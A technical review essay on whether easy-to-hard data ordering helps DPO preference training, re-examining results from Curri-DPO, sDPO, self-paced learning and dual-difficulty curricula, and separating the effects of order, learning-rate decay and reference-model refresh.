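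Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which is a stricter test. They trained three models on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the run they describe most fully, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the margins of pairs the model already ranked correctly.

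The margin formula shows why a ranking is so hard to reverse. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the chosen one. Let $q$ be the trained model's lead in the other direction, its log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. Then

$$m=\beta\,(q+c)$$

The model ranks the pair correctly, giving the chosen answer the higher probability, only once $q$ reaches 0, which happens when $m$ reaches $\beta c$. With $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin has to reach 2, and by then the pair's weight has dropped by about three quarters, from 0.50 to 0.12. Reordering the data doesn't change this threshold, because it depends only on $\beta$ and the reference model.

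Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate of the Pythia model over a single pass. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the parameters moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the model's ability to write. If so, the last pairs in any schedule train a model that is already close to this decline or past it. A late fall in win rate would then not show that the late pairs caused the harm, unless a shuffled run of the same length held up better. Gao and colleagues included shuffled runs for comparison.

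### Do easy pairs give a clearer start?

The usual argument for easy-first order is that clear pairs move the model in the right direction early in training. In a batch of near-ties, many labels are close to coin tosses, so the pairs' gradients partly cancel and leave mostly noise. In a batch of clear pairs, the gradients should agree more. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, that the weights DPO gives to clear pairs are steadier. This argument can apply only after the first few steps, because all pairs start with equal weight.

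This remains a conjecture for DPO, and the evidence is mixed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that an easy-first warm-up followed by random order can improve a pretrained model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, a 2026 analysis of small models, compared random order with three orderings based on properties such as word frequency. It found that all the runs went through the same phases of learning, and that the ordering mainly changed which data the model saw in each phase.

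The closest DPO evidence goes against a large effect. Gao and colleagues trained only on the easier pairs, as ranked by validation loss, once shuffled and once sorted. The results were similar, so a clearer start made little difference within that subset. The comparison does not test the stronger claim that a model learns hard pairs better after easy ones. To test that, both runs would have to include the hard pairs, and the test would have to measure the model's margin on held-out hard pairs.

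### Does the model forget the early pairs?

In the invented example with conflicting groups, training on the hard pairs cut the easy margin from 2.05 to 1.21. The weights can partly correct this if the easy pairs appear again, because a pair's weight rises as its margin shrinks. In a single pass sorted from easy to hard, no easy pairs appear after the hard ones, so this correction doesn't happen.

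Gao and colleagues tested whether forgetting caused the drop in performance when their sorted runs reached the hardest pairs. They filled part of every batch with randomly drawn pairs and sorted only the rest, so that the model kept seeing easy pairs until the end. Performance still dropped, which makes forgetting an unlikely main cause for a Mistral model trained on Argilla's mixture. But the random draws also introduced hard pairs from the start, so the test changed two things at once. It also doesn't rule out forgetting in longer schedules or in those that completely replace one group of pairs with another.

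*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes measuring retention more directly, by computing the finished model's loss on the training data in the order it first saw them. The lowest point of the resulting curve marks the stage of training whose data the model fits best. In pretraining with a learning rate that falls in steps, this point can come well before the end. When the researchers inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of the run, the data worked best where the curve was lowest. Applied to DPO, the method would need only one extra pass over the pairs, to compute each pair's margin under the final model and plot it against the pair's place in the schedule.

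According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), lowering the probability of a rejected answer that is already improbable concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely, and this effect grows stronger as DPO proceeds. Pairs seen late in training may therefore have more of this side effect than early ones.

### The learning rate

Training multiplies every gradient by the learning rate, which normally changes during a run. A typical schedule rises to a peak over the first 10% of the steps and then falls in a straight line to zero. If $s$ is the fraction of the run completed, the rate after the warm-up is

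$$\frac{\eta(s)}{\eta_{\max}}=\frac{1-s}{0.9}$$

The learning rate is 0.89 of its peak at 20% of the run and 0.11 of its peak at 90%. If two pairs have the same DPO weight and direction vectors of the same length, the one at 20% gets a step eight times as large as the one at 90%. With cosine decay to zero after the same warm-up, the other common schedule, the ratio is about 32. The DPO weight can't make up for this difference because it starts at one half and can at most double.

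Under the straight-line schedule, the harder half of the pairs receives 28% of the learning rate summed over an easy-first run, and the hardest third receives only 12%. In a hard-first run, the harder half receives 72%. Comparing the two orders therefore also compares small and large steps on hard pairs. The exception is a schedule that restarts the learning rate at each stage, which would give every stage the same total if the stages are equally long.

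Only experiments can show whether this arithmetic changes results, and those done so far come from pretraining. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a much lower validation loss than the shuffled data. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value, and eventually became negligible.

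The benchmark scores follow the same pattern, though less neatly. With a learning rate that stays constant until it drops near the end, sorted data averaged 50.3 and shuffled data 50.6. With a constant rate and an average over the last six saved versions of the model, sorted data scored 51.0 and shuffled data 49.9. Under cosine decay, however, sorted data was still 0.6 points ahead, although the theory predicts its smallest gain there.

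Training without learning-rate decay can leave more gradient noise in the final model. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain that a high learning rate early on moves the model away from its starting point, while a low rate at the end averages out this noise. They found that a straight-line decay to zero worked best in ordinary pretraining. Luo and colleagues got good results from a compromise, lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak.

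The learning rate schedule can reverse which data order works best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs in which a model moved from general web text to a limited supply of mathematical text. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate decayed throughout, while saving all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate was constant. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high until well after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. Similarly, in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the rate had stayed high until then, but hurt slightly under cosine decay.

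These studies put the most valuable data last and measured success on the same kind of data. An easy-first DPO schedule puts the hardest pairs last, and researchers disagree about whether those pairs are valuable. If they are, a decaying learning rate reduces how much the model learns from them, and reports of small gains from easy-first order may underestimate what it could achieve. If the hard pairs are harmful, the decay limits the damage. Easy-first order would then beat random order even if the sequence itself had no benefit, because the low learning rate reduces the hard pairs' influence.

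Gao and colleagues raised and lowered the learning rate in their sorted runs, and performance still dropped at the hardest pairs, no later than before. A badly chosen rate is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop. But these runs don't separate the effect of order from that of step size, because multiplying the whole schedule by a constant doesn't change the ratio between early and late steps. No published DPO experiment appears to vary both the shape of the schedule and the order of the pairs.

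Two additional runs would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the learning rate. One would keep the easy-first order but hold the learning rate constant. The other would shuffle the pairs, also at a constant rate, and multiply each pair's loss by the learning rate that pair would have had in the ordinary easy-first run. If this second run did as well as the ordinary easy-first run, the benefit would come from taking smaller steps on hard pairs, not from their order.

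## Did the first easy-to-hard schedule for DPO gain from its order?

Pattnaik and colleagues' schedule, Curri-DPO, differs from ordinary DPO in three ways. It trains on three pairs per prompt instead of one, presents them from easy to hard, and replaces the reference model twice during training. The complete method beat ordinary DPO on most of their tests, but the gain was much smaller in the runs that changed the order and kept the reference model fixed.

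### Three rounds and three reference models

Pattnaik and colleagues drew 5,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback and formed three pairs for each (R1–R4, R1–R3 and R1–R2), or 15,000 pairs in total. They started from a version of Zephyr-7B trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences. Doubling the number of prompts changed the results very little.

The first round trains this model on the R1–R4 pairs, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The second round continues training on the R1–R3 pairs, and the third on the R1–R2 pairs. Each of these later rounds uses the model from the end of the previous round as its new reference, so it measures progress only from that point. With batches of 32 pairs, one pass over a round's 5,000 pairs takes about 156 updates.

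A parallel experiment used a Mistral-7B model and 5,000 English conversations from OpenAssistant.

GPT-4 judged the models on three sets of prompts besides MT-Bench: the 80 questions of Vicuna bench, the 218 of the WizardLM test set, and held-out prompts from the training dataset (1,000 for UltraFeedback, 242 for OpenAssistant). On these three sets, it compared each trained model with the model before preference training. The win rate counts a tie as half a win.

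### Order without a reference refresh

Four of the runs used the same three pairs per prompt but presented them differently. The ordered runs in this table sort pairs by GPT-4's scores when training Zephyr and by human ratings when training Mistral.

| Run | Zephyr: MT-Bench | WizardLM | Held-out | Mistral: MT-Bench | WizardLM | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, fixed reference | 6.91 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 5.44 | 65.2 | 62.4 |
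| One ordered run, fixed reference | 7.04 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 5.39 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Ordered rounds, fixed reference | 6.94 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 5.36 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| Ordered rounds, reference refresh | 7.43 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 5.71 | 81.8 | 75.9 |

On MT-Bench, the complete method scores 0.52 above shuffled training for Zephyr. Dividing the training into ordered rounds contributes 0.03 of that gain, and refreshing the reference model contributes the other 0.49. For Mistral, training in ordered rounds scores 0.08 below shuffled training, and refreshing the reference model then adds 0.35.

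Pattnaik and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 for their MT-Bench scores. This probably describes repeated grading of the same model, because they mention rerunning the tests. Scores would vary more if the model were also retrained from scratch. In either case, a difference of 0.03 is within the noise.

The win rates give the easy-to-hard order more support. The researchers also ran both ordered variants with pairs sorted by the reference model's log-probability gap, for a total of eight ordered runs with a fixed reference across the two datasets. Seven of the eight beat shuffled training on WizardLM, and seven did so on the held-out prompts, but only four did on MT-Bench and only two on Vicuna bench. These comparisons also share just two shuffled runs, one per dataset, so a shuffled run that happened to do poorly would make all four ordered runs on that dataset look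 good.

The log-probability order produced the most striking result for order alone, an MT-Bench score of 7.36 for Zephyr with no refresh. That result deserves little weight because the same recipe scored 5.19 for Mistral, which is 0.25 below shuffled training.

 

The two kinds of ordered run are also hard to reconcile. Both present the same pairs in the same order against the same fixed reference, yet the rounds beat the single run by 8.5 points on WizardLM and 10.4 on Vicuna bench for Zephyr. A likely difference is the learning rate, which would start afresh in each round but decay once over a single run. Whatever the cause, something other than order and reference moved the win rates by more than the order did. (One passage in the paper describes the single ordered run as randomly batched. That is probably a slip, because the paper reports separate results for two different orders of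 the same pairs.)

The ordered models may also have trained less than the shuffled one. The shuffled run made three passes over all 15,000 pairs, while Pattnaik and colleagues describe the ordered rounds as using one set of pairs per pass. If that description is literal, the shuffled model saw every pair three times and the ordered models saw every pair once. If three passes were too many, the shuffled baseline is weaker than it should be, and a gain from shorter training would be mistaken for a gain from the order.

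### The missing run

Setting the MT-Bench scores for Zephyr out by order and reference shows which comparison is absent.

| | Fixed reference | Reference refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | 6.91 | not run |
| Ordered rounds | 6.94 | 7.43 |

The published ablation does not show whether refreshing the reference model is enough to produce the gain or works only when the rounds go from easy to hard. Splitting the 15,000 pairs at random into three rounds, with a refresh after each, would test this. A score near 7.4 would mean that the refresh is enough, while a score near 6.9 would mean that the easy-to-hard order is also necessary.

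There is a good reason to expect the refresh to matter by itself. The best possible model under the DPO objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose that each round reaches this optimum, and write $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the rewards that fit the pairs of each round. With a refresh after every round, the factors multiply, and the final model is

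$$\pi_3(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y)+r_3(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If the three rewards are the same, this equals a single DPO run with $\beta$ divided by three. The refresh therefore lets the model move much further from its starting point. With a fixed reference, by contrast, a round that reached its optimum would leave only its own reward in the formula and erase the earlier ones.

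The sum in the exponent is also the same in any order. Order can still matter in practice because real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but the formula suggests that training on shuffled pairs with a fixed reference and a smaller $\beta$ would be a second useful control.

The refresh improved 14 of 16 scores across both datasets and both ways of sorting, so it helped more consistently than the order did. One of the two exceptions was a large drop in Zephyr's MT-Bench score with the log-probability order, from 7.36 to 7.01, although all three win rates rose.

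Pattnaik and colleagues also ran SPIN, a self-play method that updates the reference between rounds but has no easy-to-hard order. On the same 5,000 prompts, its MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 after the first round to 7.03 after the second and 7.04 after the third. However, SPIN also generates new rejected answers in every round, so these could also explain the gain, not just the updated reference.

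### One pair or six

Training on a single pair per prompt shows what each level of difficulty contributes.

| Pairs used | Zephyr: MT-Bench | WizardLM | Held-out | Mistral: MT-Bench | WizardLM | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R4 only | 7.08 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 5.32 | 69.5 | 67.4 |
| R1–R3 only | 7.14 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 5.42 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| R1–R2 only | 6.84 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 5.19 | 60.3 | 57.8 |

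The hardest pairs are the worst training data in every column. Pattnaik and colleagues conclude that the R1–R4 pairs are the best, but both models score highest on MT-Bench when trained on the middle pairs.

For Zephyr, training on the easy R1–R4 pairs alone also beats the ordered rounds with a fixed reference model on MT-Bench, WizardLM and Vicuna bench, but scores 0.3 points lower on the held-out prompts. So without refreshing the reference model, adding the harder pairs after the easy ones brought no clear benefit.

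The later rounds helped when the reference model was refreshed. Zephyr's MT-Bench score rose from 7.06 after the first round to 7.14 after the second and 7.43 after the third, and its held-out win rate rose from 77.2% to 86.4% and then 87.9%. The third round, which used the hardest pairs, added more on MT-Bench than the second, but both rounds began with a refresh of the reference model.

Using all six possible pairs took six rounds, with MT-Bench scores of 6.96, 7.26, 6.98, 7.46, 7.41 and 7.32. The best score, after the fourth round, was only 0.03 above the best with three pairs.

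These figures also show roughly how much results vary between runs. The first round of the three-pair schedule, the first round of the six-pair schedule and the R1–R4 baseline all train the same starting model on the same kind of pair with the same reference. Their MT-Bench scores are 7.06, 6.96 and 7.08, and their held-out win rates are 77.2%, 82.1% and 82.9%. Some of that spread may come from different training lengths. But because the win rates differ by up to 5.7 points, the 3.9-point lead of ordered rounds with a fixed reference over shuffled training on the same test is weak evidence that the order helped.

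### Running the schedule backwards

The best evidence for the order comes from Tulu-13B, a larger model that Pattnaik and colleagues trained in both directions.

| Run | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R4 only | 7.00 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| Easy to hard | 7.05 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Hard to easy | 6.98 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |

Easy-first order leads hard-first order by only 0.07 on MT-Bench but by 5.0, 5.5 and 3.3 points on the win rates. Both orders use the same pairs and, presumably, the same refresh after each round, so the refresh can't explain the difference.

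The lead on Vicuna bench is four questions out of 80, and the lead on WizardLM is about 12 out of 218. If every comparison is treated as an independent win or loss, the standard errors for the three differences are roughly 6.5, 4 and 2 points. No single difference is clearly beyond chance, but the differences on all four tests are in the same direction. These standard errors are probably too large, since ties and the shared prompts both reduce the noise. But they leave out the variation between training runs, which the Zephyr results suggest is considerable.

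Pattnaik and colleagues also did not report a shuffled run for Tulu-13B. Without one, we can't tell whether easy-first order helped or hard-first order hurt. The hard-first run scored about the same as a run trained only on the R1–R4 pairs, which came last in the hard-first order.

### The missing run in another experiment

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a similar staged method in *sDPO* and did include random stages. Because DPO rewards a model for separating the two answers more widely than the reference model does, they regard the reference as a lower bound on the result and expect a better-aligned reference to produce a better model.

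A preliminary experiment that did not order the pairs supported this. Two Mistral-based models were each trained on UltraFeedback twice, once with the usual reference model and once with another company's model that had already gone through DPO. With the DPO-trained reference, the average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 68.87 to 70.13 for one model and from 68.41 to 69.72 for the other. A much larger reference model without the same preference training lowered the first score and raised the second by half a point, so the reference model's size does not explain the gains.

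In sDPO, the model from one stage becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next. Kim and colleagues ranked whole datasets, rather than individual pairs, by how often the starting model already favoured the chosen answer. They presumably measured this by raw probability, because the implicit margins are all zero at that point. This put about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca first and about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback second. The model was SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters.

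| Run | Average of four benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| Random stages, reference refresh | 72.56 | 67.81 |
| Easy dataset first, reference refresh | 74.31 | 72.45 |

With randomly filled stages, refreshing the reference model gave no gain over ordinary DPO. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that random stages scored slightly below ordinary DPO, while sorted stages scored above it. These results are evidence against the idea that the refresh alone produced Curri-DPO's gains. They also count against Kim and colleagues' explanation, since a stricter lower bound should have helped the random stages too.

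But sorting by dataset also changes which data the model trains on last. The sorted run ends with a long stage of only UltraFeedback, while the random run mixes both sources throughout. Kim and colleagues did not report a run with the datasets in the opposite order, which would have shown whether difficulty or the choice of final dataset mattered. About two thirds of the sorted run's lead over the random one comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the sorted run was slightly worse. On MT-Bench, sDPO scored 7.43 and ordinary DPO 7.35, a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.52 between Curri-DPO and shuffled training.

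Updating the reference model has since become a research topic in its own right. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) groups sDPO with TR-DPO, which also updates the reference during training, and contrasts both with methods that remove the reference model. In Curri-DPO, the most plausible explanation is that ordering the data and updating the reference help in combination, because the fixed-reference runs show little gain from order alone, and the random stages in the two other experiments show no gain from updating the reference alone. The random-stage control, which is key to this explanation, comes from different models and data, so the explanation remains a conjecture about Curri-DPO.

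### Later comparisons with shuffled data

Pang and colleagues compared random order with a single sort by rating gap, using DPO to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They report that sorting improved results on AlpacaEval 2, but show the comparison in a chart without exact values. Their sorted run is similar to the single ordered run of Pattnaik and colleagues, which had no consistent advantage. For the ordinary DPO baseline in their main comparison, Pang and colleagues used a published model instead of training their own. If the random-order result comes from the same model, the two runs may differ in training settings as well as order.

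*Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. It used DPO to train small Llama models to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but factually wrong answers. The rejected answers were deliberately deceptive, and were sorted by how well the context supported them, as scored by a separate fact-checking model. On the medical test MedHallu, the 1-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.664 with the curriculum and 0.528 with randomly selected examples. On the general test HaluEval, the scores were 0.611 and 0.446. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the model flags.

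These gains are less impressive than they look. On MedHallu, the model's precision of 0.511 and its F1 together imply that it flagged about 95% of the hallucinations. Its accuracy was only 0.527, so it must also have flagged nearly all the correct answers. The reported figures imply that about half the test answers were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than the trained model's. On HaluEval, the model's accuracy was 0.468, worse than a coin toss. The curriculum may mainly have made the model more likely to call an answer false. It is also unclear whether the random run used the same pairs in a different order or a different selection of pairs.

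*mR3* (2025) compared six orders for training multilingual models that judge other models' answers, including random, easy-first, hard-first and versions that began with English. The researchers measured difficulty by how often another language model judged an example correctly, and broke ties by treating longer examples as harder. Easy-first order did best on a validation set, and they adopted it. However, picking the best of six runs tends to overstate the winner's advantage, and these models learn to judge answers rather than write them.

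The clearest null result comes from outside preference training. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested several curricula on deductive reasoning problems, using both supervised training on worked examples and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Across datasets, models and training methods, easy-first order had no consistent advantage over random sampling on problems unlike those in training. The differences between curricula were negligible compared with the effect of training, and answer length was about the same for every curriculum.

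This test covers more conditions than any comparison on preference pairs, but difficulty means something different here. A hard reasoning problem has a definite answer that takes more work to reach, whereas a hard preference pair may have no clearly better answer. The null result is therefore little evidence about pairs whose answers are almost equally good. It does agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that sorted and shuffled runs gave similar results on the easier preference pairs.

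## Does it help to add prompt difficulty, or to let the model choose the order?

A curriculum like Curri-DPO fixes the order before training and sorts pairs only by how far apart the two answers are. Li and colleagues also sorted pairs by how demanding the prompt is, and in a second version they used the model's own losses to choose the next group of pairs. Choosing pairs by loss comes from a 2010 method that does not carry over directly to DPO.

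### Self-paced learning and the loss of 0.693

In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, pointed out that a curriculum needs someone to say which examples are easy, and that what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. Their alternative, self-paced learning, leaves the decision to the current model. Let $L_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the example takes part in training and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from the usual penalty on large parameters, each round minimizes

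$$\sum_i v_i\,L_i(\theta)-\tau\sum_i v_i$$

Each included example adds $L_i-\tau$ to this total, and each excluded example adds nothing, so the best choice is to include only the examples with a loss below the threshold $\tau$. The algorithm alternates between fitting the model to the included examples and updating which examples are included. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.3 and repeats until every example is included. The first threshold includes more than half the data.

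Kumar, Packer and Koller tested self-paced learning on models with hidden variables, where ordinary training easily gets stuck in a poor solution. On the task of grouping nouns that refer to the same thing, self-paced learning found a significantly better solution in 11 of 40 settings, and ordinary training found a significantly better one in 1. On DNA sequences, the two methods' test errors differed by at most 0.6 percentage points for four of the five proteins. For the other protein, ordinary training sometimes got stuck, and its average error was 35.4%, compared with 30.8% for self-paced learning.

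This method fails at the first step of DPO because every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so any loss threshold would select either all of the pairs or none. Kumar, Packer and Koller began with two rounds of ordinary training on all examples, and DPO would need a similar warm-up on shuffled pairs before the pairs could be ranked by loss. Refreshing the reference model would then undo the warm-up by returning every loss to 0.693.

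Even after a warm-up, the rule has a side effect in DPO. The weight of a pair in the gradient follows directly from its loss:

$$\sigma(-m)=1-e^{-L}$$

A limit on the loss is therefore also a limit on the weight. With a threshold of 0.6, training uses only pairs with a weight below 0.45, which the model has already begun to learn. This excludes clear pairs with wrong labels, whose loss is high, but also postpones correctly labelled pairs the model hasn't learned yet.

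According to *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015), a curriculum fixed in advance doesn't adjust to feedback from the learner, while self-paced learning cannot use prior knowledge about difficulty and is prone to overfitting. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches by using outside measures to sort the pairs into groups and the model's losses to choose among the groups.

### Measuring the difficulty of a prompt

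Li and colleagues first tested an ordinary DPO model on different parts of UltraFeedback. Its win rate against the model before preference training was 22.2 points lower on complex prompts with close answers than on simple prompts with clearly different answers. Even when the reward gap was similar, the win rate differed by up to 15 points between prompts of different complexity.

To measure prompt complexity, they had the model write ten answers to each prompt before preference training, with some randomness in the choice of words. Another model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, then computed the perplexity of each answer $y$ with $n$ tokens:

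$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the text before it. Prompt complexity is the standard deviation of the ten answers' perplexities. In an invented example with four answers, perplexities of 4, 5, 4 and 5 give a complexity of 0.5, while 4, 9, 5 and 14 give 3.9.

The measure is based on the idea that tightly constrained prompts produce similar answers and difficult prompts produce varied ones. It had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity, 0.71 with the number of reasoning steps needed, and only 0.31 with prompt length. But it probably also reflects how open-ended a prompt is. A request for a short poem allows very different answers without needing much reasoning, while a model may give ten similar wrong answers to an arithmetic problem.

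The ranking of prompts stayed much the same when Li and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, the number of answers or the model that computed perplexity. They estimated that processing UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts takes about 18 GPU hours. This is probably too low, because it leaves 0.8 seconds for each batch of eight answers, and each answer can be up to 512 tokens long.

Their other measure is the reward gap, which they call pairwise distinguishability. They computed it from GPT-4's scores and, as a check, from those of the reward model ArmoRM. Its correlation with prompt complexity on UltraFeedback is only 0.12, so the two measures order the pairs quite differently.

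### An order for nine cells

Li and colleagues split the pairs into thirds by prompt complexity and into thirds by reward gap, making a 3 by 3 grid with 6,400 to 7,800 UltraFeedback pairs in each cell. They trained on one cell at a time and compared four fixed orders. Complexity-first order goes through all the simple prompts, from wide gaps to narrow ones, before moving to more complex ones. Gap-first order goes through all the wide gaps, from simple prompts to complex ones, before moving to narrower gaps.

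The other two orders move diagonally, so that both kinds of difficulty rise together. Let $k$ be the complexity rank of a cell, from 1 for simple to 3 for complex, and $m$ its gap rank, from 1 for wide to 3 for narrow. Both diagonal orders sort the cells by $k+m$. When two cells have the same sum, one order takes the simpler prompts first and the other takes the wider gap first. The wider-gap version sorts by

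$$3(k+m)+m$$

The cell with simple prompts and wide gaps has a value of 7 and comes first. Next come medium prompts with wide gaps (10) and simple prompts with medium gaps (11). The full order is:

| | Wide gap | Medium gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium prompts | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Complex prompts | 4 | 7 | 9 |

To soften the change from one cell to the next, each stage after the first also includes a random sample from the previous cell, equal to 20% of the current cell's size, so about one in six pairs in these stages is a repeat. Because the repeats come only from the previous cell, the stage with the hardest pairs includes none of the easiest.

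Unlike Curri-DPO, the method does not refresh the reference model at fixed points. It does so whenever the trained model has drifted too far from the reference, with drift defined as

$$\hat D=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

If the answers $y$ come from the trained model, this estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Every 100 steps, the method checks the average over the last 100 batches and refreshes the reference if the average exceeds 0.05.

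However, Li and colleagues also say that they reuse the log-probabilities already computed for the DPO loss, which are for answers in the dataset, not answers written by the trained model. DPO can make both answers in a pair less probable. This average is then negative and the refresh doesn't happen, however far the model has moved. If the average does rise, a threshold of 0.05 is very low for log-probabilities summed over whole answers, so the refresh could happen at most of the checks. The paper doesn't report how often it happened.

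### Letting the losses choose the next cell

In the self-paced version, the algorithm measures the DPO loss on held-out pairs from each cell after every stage. It then computes how much the loss has fallen since the stage before:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathcal{L}^{(t-1)}_{k,m}-\mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{k,m}$$

The next cell is the one whose loss has fallen the most among those not yet used for training. Before training, every cell has the same loss, 0.693, so this rule can't choose the first cell, and Li and colleagues don't say how they choose it. For the second cell, the largest fall is also the lowest loss, so the rule makes the same choice as the original self-paced learning. After that, it chooses the cell whose loss has recently improved the most.

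This improvement comes entirely from training on other cells. Li and colleagues treat it as the expected gain from training on the cell itself, but if the model improves on a cell without training on it directly, it may have less left to learn from that cell.

Refreshing the reference model could also distort the choice of cell. Suppose the held-out loss is 0.55 in one cell and 0.65 in another, and a refresh then returns both to 0.693. The computed improvement is −0.143 for the first cell and −0.043 for the second, so the rule selects the second, where the model had made less progress. Measuring every loss against the original reference model would avoid this, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they did.

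The description is also inconsistent about whether the method repeats cells. The formula includes only cells the model hasn't trained on, but according to the text, the method occasionally revisits cells. If it does, the self-paced run gives some cells extra training that they didn't get in any fixed order, so its score reflects that training as well as the order.

### Results on two datasets

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on OpenAssistant. They report averages over five random seeds.

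| Run | Llama 3: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.52 | 28.4 | 22.1 | 7.21 |
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 28.6 | 7.68 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 7.60 |
| Prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 7.65 |
| Reward gap only | 8.28 | 38.5 | 32.1 | 7.82 |
| Grid, gap-first | 8.32 | 38.8 | 32.6 | 7.88 |
| Grid, complexity-first | 8.35 | 39.2 | 33.0 | 7.91 |
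| Grid, diagonal, simpler prompts first | 8.42 | 40.5 | 34.2 | 8.02 |
| Grid, diagonal, wider gaps first | 8.48 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 7.98 |
| Grid, self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8 | 35.6 | 8.05 |

Sorting by prompt complexity alone did about as well as ordinary DPO. Sorting by both prompt complexity and reward gap, in a diagonal order, raised the MT-Bench score by up to 0.20 over the gap-only curriculum.

The self-paced run has the best average on every test, but its lead over the best fixed order on MT-Bench is only 0.04 for Llama 3 and 0.03 for Qwen2.5. Given the reported spread between seeds, the Llama 3 lead is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The self-paced rule has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose the order in advance. The better diagonal differed between the two datasets, and the self-paced run matched or slightly beat it on both.

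The difference between the fixed orders is harder to explain. The wider-gaps-first diagonal swaps the third and fourth cells of gap-first order, and the sixth and seventh, but leaves the other five in place. Yet it scored 8.48 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.32 for gap-first order, and 2.4 points higher on Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench difference is equal to most of the gain from sorting by reward gap rather than using random stages. It is also more than four standard errors, so variation between seeds is an unlikely cause. Either the final model is remarkably sensitive to small changes in order, or the runs also differed in something else, such as the number of reference refreshes.

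This also weakens an argument that Li and colleagues make for their fixed orders. The self-paced run found an order that had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82 with the wider-gaps-first diagonal, and they take this similarity as a sign that the diagonal is close to the best possible order. A correlation of 0.82 means that the two orders differ on about three of the 36 pairs of cells. Gap-first order is even closer to the diagonal, differing on only two pairs (a correlation of 0.89), but it scored 0.16 lower than the diagonal.

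### Larger models and human judges

With Llama 3 at 70 billion parameters and three seeds, Li and colleagues report MT-Bench scores of 8.82 for ordinary DPO, 8.95 for the gap-only curriculum and 9.12 for the wider-gaps-first diagonal. The Arena-Hard scores were 48.5, 50.8 and 53.2. On Arena-Hard, the diagonal leads the gap-only curriculum by 2.4 points, or 4.7% in relative terms, though the paper calls the 4.7% an absolute improvement. The gains persist in this larger model, but these experiments had no run with random stages, so they don't show what causes the gains.

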